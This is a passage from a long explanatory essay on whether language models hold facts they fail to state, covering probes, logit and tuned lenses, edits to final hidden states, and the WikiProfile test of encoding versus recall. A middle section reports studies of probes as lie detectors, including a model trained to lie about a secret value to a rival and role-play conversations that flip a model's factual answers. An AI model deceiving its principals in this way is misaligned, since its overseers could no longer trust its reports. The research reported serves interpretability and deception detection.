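They attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. In many disagreements, the outputs gave a wrong answer a high probability and the probe had low confidence. The probe might then give the right answer a slightly higher probability, but this is poor evidence that the model held the fact. In other disagreements, the probe had low confidence and the outputs were right, which is why combining the two helped on SciQ.

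The best evidence that a model holds a fact it doesn't express would be a probe that is confidently right while the outputs are confidently wrong. This was rare on BoolQ and SciQ but common on CREAK, where the probe was also often wrong and the outputs were close to guessing. The researchers used a single prompt for each test and thought a better one would probably have changed the result.

These models are old and small, and the objection applies less to *Inside-Out* because *K* does not depend on how confident a score is. But a small difference in scores can still decide a ranking. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065, and this pair counted as much as any other.

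### Does the probe detect truth or something that goes with it?

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled correct from those labelled incorrect. That could be correctness, but other properties may separate them equally well.

The probe in *Inside-Out* could have learned to prefer tidy names rather than correct answers. In training, every correct example matched the database's wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce odd text. The correct answers added by hand were also database names, and the wrong answers were samples from the model. Villuri and colleagues found a similar problem when they had models write out conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did, because wrong answers were often fragments.

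*Inside-Out* doesn't test for style directly, but some of its results suggest that style is not the whole explanation. The probe also improved the choice among sampled answers, without any added database names. That improvement was small, however, and the more striking results depend on the added answers. A useful control would also add the database name of a wrong person or company. If the probe ranked the right name first in 9% of questions and the wrong name first in 1%, style would explain little of the result.

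The probe might also have learned to detect the model's preferred answer, since every correct training example was a greedy answer. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes trained to predict which option a model would choose were often more than 90% accurate, and they did better than probes trained to find the right option. But a probe that tracked the preferred answer would have put "BMW" first in the Volvo example, and this probe put it fifth.

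Question difficulty is less of a concern. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's hidden states predict its own mistakes better than another model's hidden states do. On full test sets they had little or no advantage, partly because the models tended to fail on the same questions. On questions where the two models differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The factual result suggests that hidden states contain some information about what that model can recall. *Inside-Out* compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't favour one answer over another.

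Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, show that a probe can fail badly when its training examples leave open which property it should detect. They trained probes on true and false statements using a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes classified 81% to 83% of new scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

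The probes had learned a feature that correlated with truth in the original examples but not in the negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe might learn instead of truth, including "commonly believed" and "asserted in textbooks". More varied training examples can rule some of these out, but researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are widely believed.

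Contrast-Consistent Search tries to avoid the problem by doing without labels. It takes a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and looks for a probe *p* that minimises

$$L = \left(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right)^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this, accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Most of the probes had learned which statement contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that logical consistency can't single out truth. The probabilities of "*x* is true and commonly believed" and of its denial also add up to one, so a probe for that property would satisfy the formula just as well.

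Later work has answered part of this criticism. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), one study explained the failures on negation by finding that models represent truth along two dimensions, and another got probes to work across tasks by training them on more than 40 datasets. That paper concludes that models have both general and subject-specific representations of truth. However, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes generalise much less well once a task requires a few steps of computation.

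### From readable to known

Even a probe that detects truth perfectly may not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor forecasts accurately by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and buys shares according to his own mistaken beliefs. Similarly, a probe can turn information in the hidden states into correct answers that the model itself never uses.

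The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern in a network to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern to do its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. *Inside-Out* provides evidence that the first condition is met. It doesn't show that the second is, since the correct answers in its most extreme cases never appear in the output. One way to test the second condition would be to ask a question that depends on the hidden fact, such as where the maker of the Volvo B58 has its headquarters. If the model gave the headquarters of Volvo Buses, despite naming BMW when asked for the maker, that would be good evidence that it uses the fact.

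### When a probe's readings reverse

A probe that works on isolated questions can also give the opposite reading later in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. They gave the model yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer, and trained a probe on the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell factual answers from false ones. They summarised the probe's readings as

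$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here φ is the probe's score, *a*⁺ is the factual answer to question *q*, and *a*⁻ is the false one. This margin compares readings from inside the model, unlike the margins discussed earlier. It is negative when the probe scores the false answers as more factual overall.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The margin on other questions became negative. This suggested that the probe had learned to detect the answer expected in the context, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, still labelled by what is true.

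The researchers then tested the new probe after two long conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Other models or people had written most of this material, and the researchers inserted it as if Gemma had taken part. The margin for general questions stayed positive, but the margins for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in the same direction.

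| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts (either conversation) | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, the researchers counted denying conscious experience as the factual answer, which is open to dispute. The reversal also occurred on the chakra questions, which were meant to be less ambiguous.

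A live conversation with Gemma had a similar effect. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, so the problem may grow with model size. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and that its underlying knowledge hasn't changed. The speed of the switches fits this view, and the model's parameters were the same throughout.

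If so, the probe was tracking what is true according to the role. In these conversations it would have failed as a lie detector, because it rated the false answers as factual just when the model began to give them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges a related limit of its probes, which may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

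A model's hidden states can still encode the truth when a probe's readings are reversed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to report a secret value, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so its readings were almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same hidden states.

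In conversations with allies, the model is always supposed to give the true value, so training a probe on those conversations can't determine whether it detects the true value or the expected answer. With rivals, the expected answer is the opposite of the true value, so a probe that follows the expected answer gives the opposite of the true value. But the secret value was in the prompt, so the successful probe may have read a copy of it. Recovering a fact that the model has to recall from its parameters could be harder.

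The opposite-day examples were meant to separate truth from the expected answer in a similar way, but they weren't enough for the role-play conversations. Training a probe on correctly labelled answers from such conversations would show whether a probe can still detect the truth there. *Inside-Out* used one short prompt format for each model, so its probes weren't tested in such conversations, and their results may not carry over to a long conversation.

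## Why does an answer that is readable inside the model lose at the output?

Sometimes a probe finds the right answer in a middle layer, but the model produces another one. Ruscio and Thompson studied such cases at the first token of the answer, where the model commits to an answer such as "Seattle" or "Olympia". Their experiments build on the model's last step, which turns the final hidden state into a ranking of tokens.

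### From the final state to a token

A transformer, the kind of network behind the models discussed so far, builds its prediction by addition. Each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the state and compares it with one vector per token. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Its value is the token's logit:

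$$z_v = h \cdot w_v = \pi_v \, \|w_v\|$$

Here *h* is the rescaled final state, *w*ᵥ is the vector for token *v*, and ‖*w*ᵥ‖ is its length. Ruscio and Thompson call πᵥ the token's support, which measures how far the state extends in the token's direction. The vectors stay fixed after training, so a prompt can change a token's logit only by changing its support.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington state and gives "Seattle" a logit of 14 and "Olympia" a logit of 10. (The numbers are invented, and each name counts as one token with a vector of length 1.) "Olympia" has a margin of −4, so greedy decoding produces "Seattle".

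In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied this last step to the hidden states of earlier layers. This method, the logit lens, gives a ranking of tokens at every layer. In GPT-2, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, the middle ones gave words of a suitable kind, and the later ones refined them. For example, after "GPT-3, an", some layers favoured "enormous" or "massive". The method can work because layers add to the state instead of replacing it, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next.

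The logit lens can mislead when a middle layer doesn't represent tokens the way the final layer does. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared the logit lens's average predictions with the model's average final predictions. At most layers of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. A token can therefore rank high in a middle layer just because the logit lens favours it whatever the input.

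Belrose and colleagues correct for this with the tuned lens, which passes each layer's state through a learned linear map before the last step. They train the map to reproduce the model's final output rather than the right answers, so it has little opportunity to learn facts that the model lacks. Even a good lens can miss information that the model relies on, because that information may never appear as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026).

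### Read and write

Ruscio and Thompson asked eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions each from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions. They ask two things about the first token of the right answer. "Write" asks whether it has the highest final logit among content tokens, and they call the question a failure if it doesn't. "Read" asks whether the token stands out in the middle layers, compared with up to eight decoys taken from the answers to other questions of the same kind. With *s*<sub>ℓ</sub> as the score at layer ℓ, the right token *a* is readable if

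$$\max_{\ell} s_\ell(a) > \max_{d}\,\max_{\ell} s_\ell(d)$$

where *d* runs over the decoys and ℓ over the layers from 40% to 90% of the way through the network.

They computed the scores in three ways: with the logit lens, with a learned map similar to the tuned lens, and with a probe trained to pick the right answer among decoys. As a control, they trained another probe of the same design with a random candidate labeled as the right answer.

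| Method | Share of failures with a readable answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Learned map | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |
| Logit lens, learned map and trained probe all agree | 9.8–16.0% |

Each range covers the eight models. With eight decoys, a random ranking would put the right token first one time in nine, or 11%. The control probe did about that well, and the other methods did two to four times better, so the middle layers contain information that favours the right answer.

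The methods often disagree about which answers are readable. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, all three agreed on 13.4% of failures. Independent methods would have agreed on about 5%, so the three share some signal, but most of the answers that any one method finds are missed by at least one other. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, found a similar disagreement after giving three small models descriptions of objects and looking for the objects' names in the hidden states. A measure of similarity between states found name information, while a method that has the model put the state into words stayed near chance.

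The control also doesn't rule out a default preference, like the one for "London" as a birthplace, because a probe can learn such a preference from real labels but not from random ones.

A more basic problem is that the read and write tests compare the answer with different sets of tokens. To be readable, an answer has to beat at most eight decoys, but to be written it has to beat every content token. An answer could beat its decoys at every layer, including the last, and still lose to another token. It would then count as readable but unwritten even though it never fell behind its decoys. Applying the decoy test to the final state as well would show how many answers do fall behind after the middle layers.

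These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original rescaled the final state twice by mistake, and the top token in its reconstructed logits matched the model's on only 16% to 88% of test prompts. In the corrected version, the top token matches on 96% to 100%. The corrected version also withdraws a claim that models fall into two groups, one in which the right answer has too little support and one in which its competitor has too much.

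### A baseline shared by all prompts

Some tokens have high logits whatever the question. To separate this general advantage from the effect of a particular question, Ruscio and Thompson average the final states over all 500 prompts. Each state is then the average *h̄* plus a deviation Δ*h*, and because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, every logit splits in the same way:

$$z_v = \underbrace{\bar{h} \cdot w_v}_{\text{baseline } b_v} + \underbrace{\Delta h \cdot w_v}_{\text{question-specific } c_v}$$

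Subtracting the logit of the strongest competitor *b* from that of the right answer *a* splits the margin:

$$M(a) = (b_a - b_b) + (c_a - c_b)$$

In the Washington example, the split could look like this:

| Token | Baseline | Question-specific part | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Seattle | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Margin of "Olympia" | −3 | −1 | −4 |

Most of the deficit comes from the baseline, but "Olympia" would lose by 1 even without it.

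In the real models, the baseline favoured the wrong winner in 66.9% to 82.1% of failures. Some of this is a selection effect, because the token with the highest logit out of thousands will usually have a high baseline too. Repeating the calculation for the strongest losing token in successful cases would show how much of the pattern is specific to failures.

The baseline logits also correlate with how common a token is, at about 0.5 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. This suggests that models often get facts wrong because a common word starts with an advantage. To test this, Ruscio and Thompson computed a frequency direction, an average of the token vectors weighted by how common each token is, and removed it from the final state:

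$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

where *r* is the frequency direction scaled to length 1. This recovered the right first token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for removing a random direction. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it improved the right answer's margin by about one logit more than the random control did, but recovered hardly any more answers (2.2% against 2.0%). As in the table, the right answer usually also lacked support from the question itself.

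Generic continuations may behave differently. In the running example, correcting for a baseline put "Paris" ahead of "a", so a generic word could outrank the answer because of its baseline alone, which "Seattle" doesn't do. Ruscio and Thompson's prompts prevented most generic openings, so their results don't settle whether this happens.

### Raising the support for the answer

If the right answer lacks support, one can add some and see whether it wins. Ruscio and Thompson set its support to *T*, the median level among the model's own successful answers:

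$$h' = h + (T - \pi_a)\,u_a$$

where *u*ₐ is the answer's vector scaled to length 1. They also tried lowering the winner to the usual level of the strongest competitor in successful cases.

| Change to the final state | Failures in which the right first token now wins |
|---|---|
| Raise the right answer | 83.0–92.2% |
| Lower the winner | 2.6–7.6% |
| Both | 85.6–96.7% |
| Random change of the same size as raising the answer | 0.0–0.6% |

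Lowering the top-ranked wrong answer's score had little effect, which suggests that wrong answers usually rank first because the right answer's score is low, not because their own scores are unusually high.

Raising the answer doesn't always work, because token vectors can overlap. If successful answers typically have a support of 16, the edit raises "Olympia" by 6. With an overlap of 0.2, "Seattle" rises by 1.2 to 15.2 and "Olympia" wins. With an overlap of 0.5, "Seattle" rises by 3 to 17 and stays ahead. One can calculate in advance how far ahead the original winner will be:

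$$e = z_b + (T - \pi_a)(u_a \cdot w_b) - T\,\|w_a\|$$

If *e* is positive, the edit must fail. In the eight models, *e* was positive for 7.3% to 16.4% of failures. Positive values were more common in the smallest of five Qwen3 models that Ruscio and Thompson added later. Raising the answer recovered 47.0% of first tokens in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 85.4% in the one with 14 billion.

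The high recovery rates are poor evidence that the models knew the answers. The researchers choose the direction *u*ₐ because they know the right answer, so the edit supplies the information the model was supposed to provide. Raising "Tacoma" to the same level would probably make it win in many cases. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a random direction doesn't favour any particular answer. A better control would raise a wrong answer of the same type. If the wrong answer won equally often, the recovery rate would not indicate which facts the model had stored.

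Complete answers are harder to recover than first tokens. When the researchers made the edit during generation and let the model continue, the right first token appeared in 82.7% to 92.5% of failures, but the whole answer was right in only 30.5% to 38.0%. Some of the wrong answers may be other names that start with the same token. Even the whole-answer figures may overstate what the models knew, because the edit supplies the entire answer when it is one token long.

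The edit worked less well on answers that were readable in the middle layers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it released facts the model already held. Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. When they measured readability with the logit lens, the readable answers recovered less often in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points, and the difference was clear in five. The researchers consider these comparisons provisional because of how they matched records, but the Qwen3 models, where they fixed the matching, showed gaps of 8 to 31 points in the same direction.

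The design of the edit may explain part of this. It raises every answer to the same level, so an answer that starts with more support gets a smaller increase. For example, if two answers both trail by 4 but start at 10 and 6, a target of 16 adds 6 to the first and 10 to the second. In the Qwen3 models, the readable answers did start with more support than their partners, so their lower recovery rate doesn't mean they were less well stored.

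### Copying from a phrasing that works

In an experiment that doesn't give the model the answer, Ruscio and Thompson also put the same question to a model in up to four formats, such as "Question: … Answer:" and "Q: … A:", and looked for cases in which one format succeeded and another failed. They copied the last token's hidden state three-quarters of the way through the network from the successful run into the failing run, then ran the remaining layers. This recovered the right first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases. Copying a state from a successful run on a different question recovered it in 0% to 12.0%.

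The transfer is stronger evidence than the edit because the copied state comes from the model's own processing of a prompt that doesn't contain the answer, so the support for the answer has to come from the model's parameters. The successful run already provided much of that evidence, but the transfer also shows that much of the difference between success and failure had arisen before the last quarter of the network. It doesn't show that the failing run contained the answer, because the copied state replaces the one that run had produced. It also doesn't rule out a lucky guess in the successful format, since that would transfer too.

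The experiment also covers few facts, since the 500 questions yielded only 18 to 45 usable pairs per model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 failed on 358 questions in the standard format, and the search found another format that worked for at most 45 of them.

Copying smaller parts of the computation helps locate the support. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Copying only the MLP outputs from the last quarter of the network recovered 50.0% to 90.0% of the answers, against 0% to 9.7% with a different question. Copying only the attention outputs had a clear effect in just two of the eight models. Copying the outputs of a middle band of layers also recovered 38.9% to 74.2% of the answers, so the late MLPs aren't the only source.

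Another test bears on Harding's second condition for a pattern to represent something, which is that the model uses the information. In failures where the right answer was readable with the logit lens, the researchers removed the answer's direction from the layer where it was most readable. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1, so the readable signal does affect the output. But layers add to the state and mostly carry forward what is already there, so the signal could reach the output without any later layer using it.

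### Do late layers suppress the right answer?

Later layers sometimes push down an answer that was readable in the middle of the model, but this wasn't the usual cause of errors in a study of known facts. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared wordings of the same fact that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model completed correctly and incorrectly. For each kind of fact, they took the layer at which the right token most often ranked first under the logit lens. On average, that token ranked first at that layer in 78% of successes but only 31% of failures. In most failures, the model seems never to have retrieved the answer for that wording. In some, the right token rose around the 20th of 32 layers and then fell, and late MLPs contributed most to the fall.

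In a hand-checked sample of about 200 of these failures, nearly half were uncertain or irrelevant replies rather than wrong names. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But after "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it wrote that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information". This reply is closer to a generic continuation than "Seattle" is. The probability of the right token stayed low at every layer, so this example shows no sign of a suppressed answer.

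Clearer cases of suppression come from other tasks. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models had to count characters. Probes could find the right count inside the models, but the last layers reduced its advantage at the output. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the final attention and MLP blocks shifted about 9% and 8% of the probability away from the right count. The measure also rises when a wrong count gains probability, so it doesn't isolate active suppression. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), the prompts contained wrongly labelled examples, and switching off late attention heads improved accuracy almost as much as stopping the computation early. Those heads attend to the examples, so they were probably making the model follow its prompt. In both tasks, the information needed for the answer was in the prompt and not just in the model's parameters.

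Late suppression can also be useful. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that when a question has several right answers, late layers first promote all of them and then suppress those the model has already given. A model listing cities in France should give "Paris" a low score once it has written "Paris", so the low score is not evidence about whether it knows that Paris is in France.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) attributes most factual errors to deep layers and skips some of those layers. Its rationale is that shallow layers determine words such as "the" and "was", while deep layers determine facts. But if so, deep layers produce right answers as well as wrong ones, so an error that arises there did not necessarily replace a right answer. Errors can also start earlier. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), a model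 correctly answered questions about 73 sound clips from the audio. When it was given a caption instead and answered wrongly, the wrong concept typically became dominant at about the depth where right answers first emerge, and the model never revised it.

A readable answer may affect a later token rather than the next one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state affects what a model is likely to say now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked high in its middle layers, and only the last few layers switched to the next number. Similarly, "Paris" could be readable in the middle layers while the model writes "a", if it will name the city a few words later.

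## Is a fact known if it comes out only in the right context or after thinking?

A model that doesn't produce a fact after one prompt may produce it after another, or after writing out its reasoning. Whether the model knows the fact then depends on how easily it must be able to produce the fact to count as knowing it.

On one view, knowing a fact means having reliable access to it. A person who knows where the band Oasis played their first show can say so when asked, however the question is worded. Someone who remembers only after rereading the start of the band's biography has kept some trace of the fact, but nobody could rely on them for it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) turns this view into a test by separating facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts that it stored but can't produce when asked (lost keys). An ordinary accuracy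 score counts both as errors.

### Some context, every question

The test, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and has ten questions about each. Every fact links two entities, such as Oasis and the Boardwalk club.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. Both begin with the Wikipedia text up to the point where the second entity would appear, typically about 100 words. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, a question about the missing entity replaces the unfinished sentence.

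Four questions test the model's knowledge without giving it the source text. Two ask for the second entity in different wordings ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"), and two reversed questions ask for the first entity ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

The model answers each question eight times, and another model marks the answers. The grade of a question *q* is

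$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}}$$

If *E* contains the two encoding questions about a fact and *Q* the four knowledge questions, then

$$\text{encodes: } \exists\, q \in E,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows: } \forall\, q \in Q,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

Calderon and colleagues use ∃ ("for at least one") in the test for whether a model has stored a fact and ∀ ("for every") in the test for whether it knows the fact. A model that reproduces a fact in one context has stored it, even if it fails in another. On their view, knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction, so one failure rules it out.

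These invented results show a model that encodes a fact without knowing it:

| Question | Correct | Incorrect | Neither | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the source text | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Source text, then a question | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Direct question | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Direct question, reworded | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Reversed question | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reversed question, reworded | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 |

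The second row is enough to count the fact as encoded, but the last two rows mean the model doesn't know it. The first row would make the fact unencoded if encoding required success in every context. The model would count as knowing the fact if success on any one question were enough.

Generic continuations go in the "neither" column, which the formula leaves out. A model that continued "The capital of France is" with "a city of contrasts" seven times and "Paris" once would therefore get a grade of 1. If all eight continuations were generic, the result would depend on how the model answered the question that follows the source text. Calderon and colleagues included that question because a model trained to answer questions may continue a text plausibly without stating the fact.

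### What the models encoded and recalled

The researchers tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google, with and without thinking. Thinking here means text that a model writes before its answer because it was trained or prompted to. The table gives percentages of all facts for six of the models. The last column, calculated from the others, gives direct recall as a share of the encoded facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Direct recall of encoded facts |
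|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of them. With thinking, they still missed 11% and 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for the strongest models. In the Gemma models, encoded but unrecalled facts made up a growing share of errors as the models got larger, so they also conclude that scaling up a model improves what it stores but not necessarily what it can access.

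The last column is evidence against that second claim. The largest Gemma model directly recalled 47% of the facts it had encoded and the smallest only 6%, so access improved with size too. *Predictable Confabulations* found a similar trend for scholarly references across 38 models.

The definitions also create part of the gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model passed each question for 90% of facts, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two encoding questions for 99% of facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 66%. Real results aren't independent, but the number of questions still matters. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and requiring the reversed ones as well lowers this to 65%. About half of its recall gap comes from requiring the reversed questions.

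The gap between rare and popular facts was larger in recall than in encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages with the fifth from the most visited. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The relative difference in failures was larger for encoding, which failed 11 times as often for rare facts as for popular ones, while direct recall failed 2.4 times as often. Rarity therefore affects storage as well as recall, though recall failures account for more of the errors a user would see.

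The distinction between missing facts and inaccessible ones may be too sharp. Each fact could have a single strength that grows with how often it appeared in training. A weak fact might then come out after a hundred words of source text but not in response to a bare question. Rare facts would be the hardest to recall from the question alone, even without a separate problem of access, and more exposure in training would help. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found something like this when they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training.

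Nobody seems to have published WikiProfile results for models released since it came out. Later studies measure what models recall but not what they encode. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on obscure facts about which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. With thinking on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 failed on only 2% to 3% of the questions, but they gave both versions for only about half. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) had 20 models state what they knew about a topic, and none gave more than 35% of the facts in the reference texts. A model may leave out facts that it would state if asked about them, so this figure is weak evidence of how much the models encode.

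Recall in newer models still depends on the right cue. In *ShadowBench* (2026), accuracy on little-known entertainment topics fell by 21% for GPT-5.4 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the question left out the subject's name.

### Does the source text reveal a fact or give it away?

A hundred words of context might let a model work out an answer that it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by measuring encoding only with thinking turned off, which leaves less room for inference. They also told the model that selected the facts to avoid guessable ones. For example, its instructions ruled out "South Africa" as the missing word in a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg, because the country can be guessed from the city. After further checks, 36% of the candidates remained.

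Some facts that pass this screen are hard to guess. One text names three founders of the Scottish band Love and Money and stops before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. But in the instructions, "tennis player" is also rated an excellent choice after "Liam Tarquin Broady (born 4 January 1994) is a British professional", and someone who had never heard of Broady might well guess that.

The study has no control for successful guesses, such as texts about invented people or events after the models' training. One can still estimate how much guessing would matter. If a model has stored a share *e* of the facts and guesses a share *r* of the rest from context, the test reports

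$$m = e + r(1 - e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{m - r}{1 - r}$$

For Gemini 3 Pro, *m* is 0.981. If the model correctly guessed half of the facts it hadn't stored, the encoded share *e* would still be 0.96. It would have to guess about 80% of them correctly to bring *e* down to 0.90. The result is therefore fairly safe for the strongest models. It is less safe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where guessing half correctly would lower the encoded share from 76% to 53%.

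The high figures also apply only to facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in training data. A Gemini model selected these facts, so the selection may favour ones that Gemini models complete easily.

The test can also miss facts that the original training stored. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked two versions of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for the areas of lakes and other places. The base model, prompted with unfinished sentences after worked examples, was right 88% of the time. The version trained to follow instructions scored 59% in a chat and 58% with the same unfinished sentences. When one right answer among several samples was enough, the base model scored 95% and the instruction-trained version still only 69%. Later training had either erased some of the facts or made it much harder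 to get the model to produce them, and testing only the chat version wouldn't show which.

### Reversed questions

Models often learn a fact in one direction and fail to answer in the other, a problem known as the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed. For GPT-5, recall of encoded facts fell from 82.9% to 74%. But in multiple choice, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions and have trouble only with recall.

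Multiple choice doesn't establish this, because it supplies the entity that the model failed to produce. If "Oasis" is among the options, a model can check whether Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk, which requires only the forward link.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give some reason to think that models must store the reverse of a fact separately. They trained small models on artificial facts, withholding the reverse of some. Models trained in the standard way, to predict the next word, got almost none of the withheld reversals right. Other training methods raised this to between 17% and 100%, but only if the models had to predict the first entity from the rest of the sentence. Even then, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had stored two separate entries. If large models work the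 same way, some fail on reversed questions because they never stored the reversed fact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) similarly attributes the reversal curse to word order in training. Its models did almost equally well in both directions after seeing facts in both orders.

Recognising an answer is weak evidence of knowledge for another reason. Davidson and colleagues trained models on an invented fact, then changed the fact and continued training. The models then produced only the new answer, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them.

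Requiring reversed answers also seems to set a standard that people would often fail. Someone may know that a colleague's birthday is 9 March but fail to think of the colleague when asked whose birthday is 9 March. We would hardly say that they don't know the birthday. Calderon and colleagues report no results for people. They reply that their definition covers only wording and direction, not every way of asking about a fact. They also report each direction separately, so readers can apply a weaker standard. And they took care to make the reversed questions answerable. For example, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about one of them also names its director.

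The weaker standard seems better for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a particular question, while the stricter one measures how widely a model can use a fact. Without thinking, GPT-5 knew about 79% of all the facts by the weaker standard and 62% by the stricter one.

### What thinking adds

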